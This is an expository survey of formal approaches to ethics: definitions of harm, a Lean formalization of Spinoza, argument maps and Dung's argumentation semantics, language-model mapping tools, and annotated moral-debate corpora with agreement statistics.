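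*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action instead of a default level of welfare. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rates are equal. But if the default is to do nothing, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have survived without treatment. If the default is the first treatment, the second harms 16%, assuming that whether it kills a patient doesn't depend on how they would have responded to the first.

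Beckers and colleagues object that, on this approach, someone who takes the default action never does harm. A doctor who follows clinical guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The drug harms the patient, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default.

### Spinoza's axioms as parameters

Axioms can be parameters too. Baruch Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* (1677) in the style of a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (Nakamura, 2026) formalizes Part I, which covers the metaphysics of God and existence. Part I has little to do with right and wrong, but the technique used to formalize it is relevant here.

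The fifth proposition of part I of Spinoza's *Ethics* states that no two substances share an attribute. Spinoza defines a substance as what exists in itself and is conceived through itself, and an attribute as what the intellect perceives as a substance's essence. Jonathan Bennett argued that Spinoza's proof could show at most that two substances can't share *all* their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied that the proof works given the principle of sufficient reason, which says that every fact has an explanation. If two substances are distinct, something must explain the difference, and only an attribute could.

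Nakamura puts Della Rocca's premise in a class, a bundle of assumptions like the one Mathlib uses for groups. With simplified names, it looks like this:

```
class SufficientReason (Thing : Type) [EthicaWorld Thing] where
  differ : ∀ s t : Thing, Substance s → Substance t → s ≠ t →
    ∃ a, ¬ (Attribute a s ↔ Attribute a t)
```

`EthicaWorld` supplies the vocabulary, and `SufficientReason` adds the premise that, for any two distinct substances, some attribute belongs to one and not to the other. An ordinary `axiom` is available in every file that imports it, but a theorem can use this premise only if its statement includes `[SufficientReason Thing]`. If someone deletes those words, Lean rejects every proof that needed them. The drawback is that Lean's command for listing axioms doesn't show such assumptions, so readers have to look for them in the theorem's statement.

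Using the premise, Nakamura proves in six lines that substances with all the same attributes are identical. A countermodel with two substances and two attributes shows that the premise doesn't yield the fifth proposition. The first substance has both attributes and the second has only one, so they differ, as the premise requires, but they share an attribute.

Another example shows the effect of removing a premise. Spinoza's argument that God is the only substance needs the claim that any god has every attribute that any substance has. Nakamura derives this claim from two premises: that every such attribute belongs to some god, and that there is only one god. Without the second premise the proof fails, and no other proof could succeed from the first premise alone, because there is a countermodel with two gods, one of which has an attribute that the other lacks.

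These results are narrower than the abstract suggests. Nakamura writes there that the first countermodel satisfies Spinoza's stated axioms and Della Rocca's premise, but concedes in a later section that neither countermodel satisfies the full set of axioms. Two auxiliary axioms cause the problem: that every attribute is conceived through itself, and that whatever is conceived through itself exists in itself. Together they imply that every attribute is a substance, but the attributes in the first countermodel are not substances.

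A small change would seem to fix this: the two attributes could also count as substances, each being its own attribute, as the original two substances already are. Any two of the four things would still differ in some attribute, and the original two would still share one. Such a world is far from what Spinoza had in mind, and someone would still have to check in Lean that it satisfies all his axioms.

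An earlier draft had a worse problem, a theorem named as if it proved that the fifth proposition was not derivable, when its statement was just `True`. Nakamura removed it because readers could have mistaken the name for a result.

### One interface for several definitions of harm

A library of ethics could treat harm in the same way, just as Benzmüller and colleagues let researchers swap one deontic logic for another. Linglib already formalizes several competing frameworks for the same linguistic phenomenon. For harm, a class could state only what the rival definitions have in common:

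```
class HarmView where
  Harm : Case → Prop
  worsening : ∀ (c : Case) (x : Int),
    x ≤ c.after → Harm c → Harm { c with after := x }
```

Under the condition `worsening`, an event that harms someone would still harm them if it left them even worse off and nothing else changed. The temporal definition of harm, the counterfactual definition, and the definition of harm as being badly off all satisfy it. Anything that follows from this condition needs only one proof, much as one cancellation theorem in Mathlib serves every group. A theorem that needs the temporal definition would have to name it. Slow Decline could go into the library as a checked countermodel to show that the shared condition doesn't determine whether the treatment is a harm.

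However, the shared theorems would be weak. Anyone who wanted a verdict on the doctor would still have to choose a definition and defend it. Even this interface is not neutral, since it assumes that a single number can measure how well off someone is. Immerman's comparison would need a fourth number in each case, for the person's welfare if the agent had done nothing to them. Zhou's notion of harm in some respect would need separate numbers for health, money and whatever else makes a life go well.

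## Argument maps: recording the reasons for and against a moral claim

An argument map is a diagram of claims joined by links of support and attack. It can record why some philosophers accept one definition of harm and reject another. A library can hold both definitions and show where they differ, but it doesn't record those reasons. The claims in a map are written in ordinary English, so it can cover arguments that nobody knows how to formalize.

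### The parts of a map

Take the conclusion that it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms. A supporter might give this reason for it:

- Factory farms make animals suffer severely.
- It is wrong to pay for severe suffering without a good reason.

Neither claim supports the conclusion much without the other, so a mapper joins them into a single reason. "Livestock farming warms the climate" would be a separate reason, because it counts against buying meat even if animals feel nothing. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes software for students that draws a green bracket marked "because" over the claims in a reason and a red one marked "however" over the claims in an objection. A dashed border marks a premise the author left unstated.

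An objection can attack a claim or the step from one claim to another. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, illustrate the difference with the argument "The lawn is wet, so it rained." Replying that the lawn is dry attacks the premise, while replying that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts the premise but removes the reason to think it rained. Philosophers call the second kind of objection an undercut, and a map shows it as an arrow pointing at a link instead of a claim. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, uses the notation A(p3, S(p1, p2)) to mean that p3 attacks the support p1 gives to p2.

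Two careful mappers could put the same objection in different places. "One shopper's purchases don't change how many animals farms raise" is an undercut if the mapper has written only that buying the meat is wrong because animals suffer. If the mapper has also included the premise about paying for suffering, it is an ordinary attack on that premise.

### Eight arguments about meat

For a long debate, a map with every premise on it soon becomes unreadable. Yoshimi (2004), in *Mapping the Structure of Debate*, therefore puts a whole argument in each box, and a reader who wants its premises can consult a smaller map of that argument. Here is an invented debate with eight boxes:

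| | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Factory farms make animals suffer severely, so it is wrong to buy their meat. | |
| B | People need meat to stay healthy, so they have a good reason to buy it. | A |
| C | Most people can stay healthy on a well-planned vegetarian diet. | B |
| D | Animals can't make moral agreements, so their suffering doesn't matter morally. | A |
| E | Babies can't make moral agreements either, and their suffering matters. | D |
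| F | One shopper's purchases don't change how many animals farms raise. | A |
| G | Shops order in batches, so one purchase sometimes triggers a large order. | F |
| H | Farms produce a surplus, which absorbs most changes in orders. | G |

To see how argument G works, suppose that a shop orders another 100 chickens whenever it has sold 100. Only one purchase in 100 triggers an order, but that order is for 100 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one. The objection in H is that the farm fills many of those orders with chickens it would otherwise have thrown away, so the average is much lower.

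### Which arguments survive

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung presented a way to calculate which arguments a cautious reader should accept. The method needs only a list of arguments and a list of which attacks which. It does not represent the arguments' content or internal structure, or whether one argument supports another.

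Its central idea is defence. A set of arguments defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of the set attacks the attacker. In Lean this is one line:

```
def defends (S : Set Arg) (a : Arg) : Prop :=
  ∀ b, attacks b a → ∃ c ∈ S, attacks c b
```

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the procedure in a compact form. Start with the empty set, S₀. Let S₁ be all the arguments that S₀ defends, let S₂ be all those that S₁ defends, and continue until the set stops changing. Dung calls the final set the grounded extension. For the eight arguments about meat, the calculation goes like this:

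1. The empty set can't attack anything, so it defends only the arguments that have no attackers. These are C, E and H, so S₁ = {C, E, H}.
2. The only attacker of F is G, and H attacks G. So F joins, and S₂ = {C, E, F, H}.
3. A has three attackers. C attacks B, and E attacks D, but nothing in the set attacks F, so A stays out. No other argument can join either, and the procedure stops.

The main argument fails because the objection that one shopper makes no difference still stands. It doesn't follow that buying the meat is permissible, because the climate argument, which nobody put on the map, might show that it is wrong.

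### One attack more or less

The calculation is mechanical, but its result depends on what the mapper wrote down. Small changes to the map give these results:

| Change to the map | Surviving arguments | Main argument (A) |
|---|---|---|
| None | C, E, F, H | defeated |
| The mapper has never heard of H | A, C, E, G | accepted |
| G and H attack each other | C, E | undecided |
| A new argument, I, attacks F: it is wrong to take part in cruelty even if one's own part changes nothing | A, C, E, H, I | accepted |

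The version where G and H attack each other is probably the most realistic, since they are rival estimates of the same quantity. A reader following the cautious procedure then accepts neither, and leaves F and A undecided too. For readers willing to take a side, Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no conflict and defend all their own members. This map has two, {A, C, E, G} and {C, E, F, H}, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. In Dung's own example, Richard Nixon was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, but presumably not one because he was a Republican, so a cautious reader accepts neither argument.

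The last row shows how a map helps readers see which questions affect their conclusion. Anyone who accepts the new argument about taking part in cruelty can stop worrying about chicken surpluses, because G and H no longer affect the result, but the surpluses matter a great deal for anyone who rejects the argument.

A serious weakness of Dung's method is that any unanswered attack succeeds, however feeble. Dung's paper opens with an argument between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that their governments can't negotiate because the second's government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise his either. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, and the exchange stops. By Dung's method the first speaker wins because nobody has answered the accusation, whether or not it is true.

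The method also can't represent objections that work only in combination, as Nielsen and Parsons point out in *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation*. Suppose that Anna can't digest beans and is allergic to dairy. Either restriction alone leaves her plenty to eat without meat, but together they may defeat the claim that she can easily give up meat. A mapper can put both facts in one box, but then the map doesn't show that they are separate claims with separate evidence.

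### Horn's seven posters

The best-known map of a philosophical debate covers whether computers can think. Robert Horn led the project at Stanford. Yoshimi, who worked on it, reports that from 1992 to 1997 the team read more than 400 books and articles, extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors and sorted them into 77 regions, such as "Can computers be creative?" The map filled seven posters, each three feet by four.

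The team checked the entries itself. *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (Horn, 1998) lists eleven rules for deciding what to include. The team accepted only published arguments. When several authors made similar arguments, it used the earliest or best-known version, and gave the others their own boxes only if the differences mattered or had drawn separate replies. It left out nitpicking and highly technical arguments, but kept a few outrageous ones for fun.

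The team's rule of avoiding tentative arguments would be risky in ethics. Their reason was that a cartographer rarely draws a mountain that "may exist". But moral philosophers often hedge their most careful arguments, so a map that followed this rule could make the subject look more dogmatic than it is.

The mappers also needed a test for when one argument disputes another. In Yoshimi's version, an argument disputes another if its conclusion contradicts something in the other, it is relevant to the other, and its author meant it as a reply. Mappers can check relevance by turning the target into a question and seeing whether the reply tries to answer it. For example, "Computers can't think because they can't be creative" contradicts "Computers that pass the Turing test can think", but it doesn't answer whether computers that pass the test can think, so it belongs elsewhere on the map. Yoshimi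 admits that the three conditions are only strong evidence of a dispute, and that strange cases can meet all of them without being one.

Many scholars who saw the posters asked Horn what the answer was. The posters don't give one, because the team wanted readers to weigh the arguments for themselves. Horn concedes that the team still had to interpret its sources when it condensed arguments and decided where to put them.

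Printed maps go out of date as a debate continues. Open to Persuasion's *Can computers think?* (2007) announced an online version that anyone could help to edit. Horn's website still sells the posters, which are a good record of what people thought about machine intelligence before 1998 but don't cover today's language models.

A self-described hardline follower of Wittgenstein commented on the online version, DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*, that virtually all the boxes seemed confused. The host invited him to add his view. But his objection applies to any map, because boxes for answering yes or no to a question leave little room for someone who rejects the question. Anti-realists about ethics could have the same trouble with a map of whether eating meat is "really" wrong.

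### Kialo's moderators and duplicate claims

Kialo is a website where people build debates together as trees of pros and cons. Beck, Neupane and Carroll explain in *Managing conflict in online debate communities* that writers submit claims, which teams of moderators vet, accept and edit. The moderators also reorganize the debate as it grows. They often disagree with one another, and some of these conflicts distract them from their work.

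Kialo's moderators do a job similar to that of Mathlib's reviewers, but they also have to judge whether a "pro" supports the claim above it, because Kialo has no kernel to certify that.

Duplicates are a constant problem. Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims*, part of the help for the classroom version, defines them as claims that argue for the same point, even in different words. While someone is writing a claim, the site displays existing claims with similar text. That should catch "Cows feel pain" when "Cows can feel pain" is already there, but it might miss "Cattle suffer". In big classes, students rush to add the same few arguments, so Kialo Edu's *Using Kialo with Large Groups of Students* suggests that teachers enter the obvious claims in advance and assign particular students to find duplicates.

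Kialo does let users reuse a claim by linking it to several places in a discussion, which is the nearest thing on Kialo to importing a lemma. According to Kialo Edu, any later change to the claim, or to the claims beneath it, will appear in all of those places. In a discussion of how people should treat animals, for instance, "A being's suffering can matter even if it can't make agreements" could support one claim about farming and another about experiments.

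However, editing a linked claim can weaken the arguments that use it. If somebody narrows the claim to "A human being's suffering can matter even if he or she can't make agreements", it will no longer support the argument about farming or the one about experiments. On Kialo, a moderator has to notice the problem, whereas a Mathlib proof stops compiling if a change to a definition breaks it.

Kialo Edu describes how a user can reuse material from one discussion in another by cloning the original with its comments and history. This is closer to copying a file than to importing a library, because it creates another copy to maintain.

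### Diablo Canyon and the problem of weighing

Scott Alexander has turned down many grant applications from people who want to improve debate with argument maps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he argues that real disagreements rarely have the form these maps need. Even if everyone accepts that lockdowns hurt the economy, nobody can conclude that lockdowns are bad without knowing how much damage they do, comparing it with the benefits and having some theory of what is good. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil-rights grounds may reject the whole comparison. Alexander also thinks these projects will never find enough users, because few people go online hoping for a careful argument.

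In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce replies that all those further questions belong on the map, each with its own evidence and objections. Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Its staff extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. They spent about 8,000 hours on the work, or roughly 80 minutes per entry, and had not finished when the grant ran out. Joyce says the map is for people who have to make a decision and can't read everything, such as a council member with a vote the next day, so it doesn't matter that people busy arguing won't use it.

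This answers the worry about users well, since few people write for Mathlib compared with the number who could benefit from it. It only partly answers the worry about weighing. Suppose a reader agrees that chickens on factory farms suffer and that people enjoy eating them. A map can include the question of how much enjoyment would justify how much suffering, along with everything philosophers have written about it. But the reader still has to answer that question, and Dung's method doesn't help, because it treats every attack as either a complete success or a complete failure.

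### Argument maps in the classroom

The best evidence that maps are useful comes from teaching. Cullen and colleagues studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton, which ran seven times between 2013 and 2017 with 15 students each time. The students spent the sessions in groups of two or three, mapping passages of philosophy, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion and Philippa Foot's paper on killing and letting die. They also did about five and a half hours of mapping exercises a week and received detailed feedback.

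At the beginning and end of the term, the students took logical reasoning tests from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. So did 56 other first-year students, most of whom had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the others answered about 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

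The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, so they had more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found an advantage of 1.5 questions.

They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from an introductory lecture course, who had the same readings and topics for one unit. A grader who didn't know which group wrote each essay scored the seminar students 0.87 standard deviations higher overall. The seminar students did better on structure and accuracy, but their advantage was largest in understanding the arguments.

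The study can't show that the diagrams caused the improvement. The researchers couldn't assign students to groups at random, and the comparison students had no equally intensive course in analysing arguments without diagrams. Perhaps any student would improve after twelve weeks of close reading with three instructors, with or without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and were running laboratory experiments that compared diagrams with matching prose.

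More recent evidence suggests that a whole course may not be necessary. Fairleigh Dickinson University summarises 2026 research in which students gained most when they used mapping tools with short, focused instruction, and those studying in a second language benefited more than others.

These results concern students who learn to make maps. Groundwork for ethics would mostly help people who consult maps made by others, but the evidence that maps help these readers is weaker. A graduate student told Horn that the posters would have saved 500 hours in the first year of study, which is encouraging but only one person's guess.

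### Maps made by language models

At 80 minutes per entry, mapping all of moral philosophy by hand would take too long. AI could do it with far less human work, and Joyce reports that the Society Library now uses AI tools to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon map. The main question is how accurate AI-built maps are.

Pirozelli and colleagues tested a system in which a language model picks out the claims in a text, identifies the main conclusion, finds the claims that support or attack it, and then does the same for each of those claims. Further steps add unstated premises and separate undercuts from other attacks. The researchers ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 42 short arguments from a textbook, some of them philosophical, and compared the results with the textbook's own diagrams.

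The system found the right main conclusion in 92.5% of cases. It got about 81% of the links between claims right, counting only arguments where it and the textbook had at least two claims in common. Two people rated the maps from 1 to 3, and gave them an average of 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for adding nothing that the text didn't support. Only eight of the arguments contained undercuts, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the system handles them.

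Scores were very low on longer texts. For a collection of student essays, the system scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links, while an older program trained for this kind of task scored 56. This was partly because the scoring counted a link as wrong unless the system selected exactly the same words as the human annotators. When the researchers supplied the correct passages, the score for links rose to 23, still well below that of the older program, which had to find the passages itself. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

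The maps also varied considerably from one run to the next, which is more troubling for anyone who wants a shared library. The researchers suggest generating several maps and keeping the most coherent. But two maps that differ by a single attack can give opposite verdicts, as in the chicken surplus example, and the more coherent one may have left out the awkward objection.

Other systems use maps to organize the model's own reasoning. In *Guided Reasoning* (2024), a language model generates ideas about a problem, other steps turn the text into a list of pros and cons, and an algorithm builds a map from the strongest connections. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that adds editable maps to its answers. In one type of map, every argument has a confidence between 0 and 1, and software calculates the strength of the main claim from the arguments for and against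 it. Unlike Dung's method, this lets users weigh arguments, provided they can defend the numbers.

In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper. Three other language models examine the draft map, and two reject it because its supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim. The repaired map gives acceptance a strength of 40%. The researcher thinks the model has underestimated how much time is available and raises the confidence on that point from 0.60 to 0.90, which lifts the strength to 52%. The model accepts the correction, drops a related objection, and arrives at 63%.

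Nowak and colleagues also tested whether drawing a map makes the answers worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, used the type of map just described, or chose the type of map itself. In HellaSwag, the system picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

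| Model | Test | Ordinary reasoning | Map with confidences | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | HellaSwag | 90.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 20.2 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | StrategyQA | 84.6 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 25.6 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
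| Claude Haiku 5.5 | StrategyQA | 84.6 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

Most of the differences are small. The largest is DeepSeek's drop on StrategyQA, about 35 of the 682 questions. So maps don't make these models more accurate, and the maps' value depends on whether they help people find mistakes. Nowak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether they do, or whether the language models that judge the maps agree with human judges. They also caution that a map shows the reasoning a model states, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

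None of these tests is about ethics, and a similar test for moral questions would be hard to design. StrategyQA has an answer key, so anyone can count how often a map led the model to a wrong answer. There is no agreed answer to whether eating meat is wrong, so researchers would instead have to check whether people on both sides recognise their own arguments on the map.

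## The Moral Maze and other annotated debate corpora

An annotated debate corpus keeps people's original words, whereas an argument map usually restates their arguments more tidily. The corpus adds labels for the claims, the links between them and sometimes the moral values behind them. One well-known source is *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel questions witnesses about a moral issue. arg.tech's *Argument Corpora*, a list from the University of Dundee, includes 65,000 words of transcripts from the programme. Researchers at Dundee also labelled the arguments in a special edition on abortion, and *BBC Moral Maze* (Lawrence, Visser and Reed, 2018) reports 509 claims, 197 links of support and 75 conflicts in it.

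### From a recording to a graph of claims

Suppose the panel is discussing whether hospitals should pay people who donate a kidney. Ruth, a witness, says, "We should pay them. We really should pay donors." Sam, a panellist, asks why. "Fewer patients would die on the waiting list," Ruth answers. Sam asks, "Wouldn't you just be pushing poor people into surgery?"

A spoken debate has to be transcribed before it can be annotated. For *DEBISS*, de Souza, Pereira and colleagues (2026) recorded 67 computer science students in Brazil debating the effects of generative AI. A speech-to-text program produced a first transcript, which annotators corrected against the recordings. They also labelled the speakers, rejoined sentences that the program had split at a pause, and used separate lines when two students spoke at once. If Sam's "why" overlapped with the end of Ruth's sentence, an uncorrected transcript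 might attribute the word to her, and readers couldn't tell that he had challenged her.

An annotator next divides the transcript into units, each of which does one job in the argument. Each unit gets a label for what the speaker is doing, and links then join the claims:

| Unit | Content | What the speaker does | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals should pay kidney donors | asserts | |
| 2 | Hospitals should pay kidney donors | asserts again | rephrases 1 |
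| 3 | Why should they? | challenges | |
| 4 | Fewer patients would die on the waiting list | asserts | supports 1 |
| 5 | Payment would push poor people into surgery | asks and asserts | conflicts with 1 |

These labels follow Inference Anchoring Theory, which connects the moves in a conversation to the arguments people make with them. *Theoretical foundations for illocutionary structure parsing* explains the idea using a listener who arrives late. Someone who arrived just in time for unit 4 would hear only a prediction about waiting lists. They would need to have heard Sam's challenge to know that Ruth was giving a reason for paying donors. The theory therefore attaches the label "arguing" to the step from unit 3 to unit 4 rather than to unit 4 alone.

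Unit 5 is harder because Sam makes his claim in the form of a question. This is common on *The Moral Maze*. In a programme about the British Empire, Lawrence James called British conduct in a war in Kenya an aberration. Clifford Longley replied by asking whether it was typical, and whether it came from an unsustainable policy. Annotators record these as both questions and assertions, because treating them only as questions would lose Longley's argument, and treating them only as assertions would lose the invitation to agree and his option of saying later that he was only asking.

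As with an argument map, the annotator also has to decide whether Sam's objection attacks Ruth's conclusion, as in the table, or the step from 4 to 1.

The result is a graph of claims, to which anyone can apply Dung's method. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes software that does this for conversations about mathematics, where the grounded extension represents the proof or theory that the participants currently accept. Mathematicians can then formalize such a proof and have a kernel check it, but Ruth and Sam can't do anything comparable with their graph.

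### An argument from consequences

Annotators can also label the link from unit 4 to unit 1 with an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of reasoning that gives some support to its conclusion but doesn't guarantee it. Most annotators choose from a list by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, which has 60 main schemes.

Ruth's argument is an argument from positive consequences. In the version that Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, in *EthiX*, use, it has one premise and a conclusion:

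- Premise: if hospitals pay kidney donors, good consequences will occur.
- Conclusion: hospitals should pay kidney donors.

Annotators can find the right scheme by following a key like the ones botanists use to identify plants. The first question is whether the argument relies on somebody's opinion or character. Ruth's doesn't, so the annotator can skip the schemes for expert opinion, popular opinion and personal attacks.

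Each scheme comes with critical questions, which point to the ways an argument of that type can fail. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, list two sets of them for arguments from consequences. Applied to Ruth, they are roughly these:

- Would fewer patients die if hospitals paid donors? How likely is that, and what is the evidence?
- What other consequences should we take into account?

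Sam's objection answers the second question. But neither question covers the view that selling part of one's body is wrong whatever the consequences, and neither addresses whether the predicted consequence is good. The second omission hardly matters when the consequence is saving lives, but in other debates people disagree mainly about whether the consequence is good. One of the questions for arguments from values, whether most people regard the value as positive, comes closer. But a survey could answer it without showing whether most people are right.

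### Few arguments from values

The largest set of scheme labels for a single debate comes from US2016, a corpus of about 98,000 words from American election debates and the Reddit discussions about them. In *Annotating Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020) labelled all 505 arguments in the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Calvo Figueras and Agerri count only 79 arguments in the part of the *Moral Maze* material that has scheme labels.

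| Scheme | *Moral Maze* | Clinton–Trump debate |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | 18 (23%) | 48 (10%) |
| Consequences | 15 (19%) | 40 (8%) |
| Example | 11 (14%) | 81 (16%) |
| Analogy | 6 (8%) | 8 (2%) |
| Practical reasoning (from a goal to a means) | 5 (6%) | 45 (9%) |
| Personal attack (two schemes) | 1 (1%) | 52 (10%) |
| Values | 0 | 15 (3%) |

Oddly, a programme about morality has no arguments from values, partly because a scheme describes an argument's form and not its subject. Ruth is making a moral argument, but the annotator files it under consequences. The counts for "values" therefore understate how much moral argument the corpora contain. In the Clinton–Trump debate, annotators labelled only one argument "argument from rules", although many everyday moral arguments have that form.

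The small number of arguments is a bigger problem. *EthiX* adds 686 from Kialo, on 22 ethical topics such as abortion, euthanasia and cloning, and sorts them into eight schemes. One argument from values, about the trolley problem, is that many people think it illegitimate to kill the five people on the track even if they have done heinous things. Kialo's users often leave out the conclusion, so the annotators had to supply it from the debate's main question or from the claim above. Even with *EthiX*, these corpora contain fewer than a thousand moral arguments with scheme labels, which is tiny compared with Mathlib.

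### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label arguments at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *The Moral Debater*, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) checked a program's labels for moral foundations. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The program had assigned foundations to 230,000 short texts by looking up the concepts each text mentioned. Two of the researchers then judged whether its labels were right in a sample of 100. Both accepted 44 and both rejected 23, so they agreed on 67.

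Suppose that the first researcher accepted 66 labels in all and the second 55, which fits these totals. If they had decided independently, both would accept a label 0.66 × 0.55 = 36.3% of the time, and both would reject it 0.34 × 0.45 = 15.3% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 51.6%:

κ = (0.67 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.32

This matches the kappa of 0.32 that Alshomary and colleagues report, which means the two researchers' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Some of the labels are debatable. For instance, the program labeled as "care" a text arguing that abortion isn't murder because it is legal and murder is an illegal killing. Killing is a matter of care, but the reason given is about the law, which suggests "authority".

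Kappa can also be modest when annotators almost always agree. Visser and colleagues had two annotators mark arguments whose premise is about the conclusion itself, such as "We use only 10% of our brains, because Einstein said so." They agreed in 98% of cases, but kappa was 0.658. Such arguments are so rare that two annotators who nearly always answered "no" would agree about 94% of the time by chance.

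The newest of these corpora has a much higher figure than 0.32, but for an easier task. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,503 German passages from newspapers, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia discussions and other sources. A passage counts as a moralization if it uses a moral value to support a demand, as in a call to give up meat because animals suffer. A report that researchers have collected data on child poverty doesn't count, because it contains no demand.

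| Corpus | What people judged | κ |
|---|---|---|
| US2016 | units, speech acts and links | 0.61 |
| US2016, Clinton–Trump debate | argumentation scheme | 0.72 |
| Moralization Corpus | whether the passage is a moralization | 0.71 |
| Moral Debater | whether the program chose the right foundation | 0.32 |

The 0.71 figure doesn't cover the choice of moral value. One person labelled the moral value in each passage and another reviewed the labels, so most passages don't have two independent sets of labels to compare.

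### Unclear instructions or real disagreement?

Some disagreement between annotators comes from poor instructions or too little training. Visser and colleagues cite an earlier project in which annotators with minimal training labelled types of argument, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.1. Further training and better guidelines raised it to 0.307.

A list of categories can also lack one that annotators need. In the Clinton–Trump debate, Clinton proposed raising taxes on the wealthy and said it was time they paid their fair share. One annotator labelled this practical reasoning, because the tax is a means to a goal, and the other labelled it an argument from values. Both labels were sensible. Walton, Reed and Macagno describe a subtype called value-based practical reasoning, but the annotators' instructions left out subtypes.

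In other cases the speaker's words are ambiguous. When Trump referred to Clinton's "illegal server", one annotator labelled it a statement of fact and the other a statement of value. Better instructions could make annotators choose the same label, but the word "illegal" would still both describe the server and condemn it.

Becker and colleagues gave 150 passages to three experts from their own project and two student assistants, all with the same detailed instructions. The students labelled 23–24% of the passages as moralizations, while the experts averaged 38% and agreed with one another more than the students did. This suggests that experience helps, but the experts may also have agreed more because they had picked up the project's habits. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. If everyone used the word "freedom" as the only test for a moralization, kappa would be 1, but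 many of the labels would be wrong.

Agreement can hide mistakes in practice too. When the experts rechecked test set passages labeled neutral in the first round, they found 278 more moralizations. They have not yet rechecked the rest of the corpus, where similar mistakes are probably common.

Disagreement about moral values can go deeper. Sam objects that payment would push poor people into surgery. An annotator might label this as care because surgery could harm them, as fairness because only the poor would take the risk, or as liberty (a sixth foundation added by the Moralization Corpus) because they would be under pressure. Sam hasn't said which he means, so annotators have to answer a moral question themselves, namely what would be wrong with such payments. Becker and colleagues let annotators choose several labels, so they don't have to pick just one, but they still have to decide which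 ones apply.

One way to separate these causes is to ask annotators to explain their choices, then improve the instructions and have them label the same passages again. If they still disagree, the corpus should keep all their labels. Becker and colleagues had an expert settle disagreements about what counted as a moralization, which is convenient for training a model but removes information that someone studying moral concepts would want.

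### What language models can label

Becker and colleagues also tested five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models labelled 59% of the 150 passages as moralizations, far more than the experts did. They often mislabelled neutral descriptions or quotations because these contained words such as "duty" and "right". When they missed a moralization, it was usually because the passage only implied its demand.

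The models were good at putting the demands into words. Two people rated 1,095 of their attempts for accuracy, giving an average of 4.27 out of 5, with no notable difference between stated and implied demands. The models were much worse at marking the phrases that express moral values. None had an F1 score above 0.20, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. Giving credit for partial matches raised the best score to only 0.22, so most of the mistakes were not a matter of selecting a word too many or too few.

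These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But it is hard to know what a perfect model would score, because careful people might choose different phrases and values.

Links between claims are easier to score. *Efficient Argument Classification with Compact Language Models and ChatGPT-4 Refinements* (Pietron, Olszowski and Gomułka, 2024) used a small model to classify the link between pairs of claims in US2016 as support, conflict, rephrasing or none. The model's F1 score was 62 out of 100, which rose to 72.5 when the researchers passed the quarter of pairs with the lowest confidence scores to GPT-4. The mapping system that Pirozelli and colleagues tested in 2026 also did well on links, but the test used short textbook arguments, which are much tidier than a live debate.

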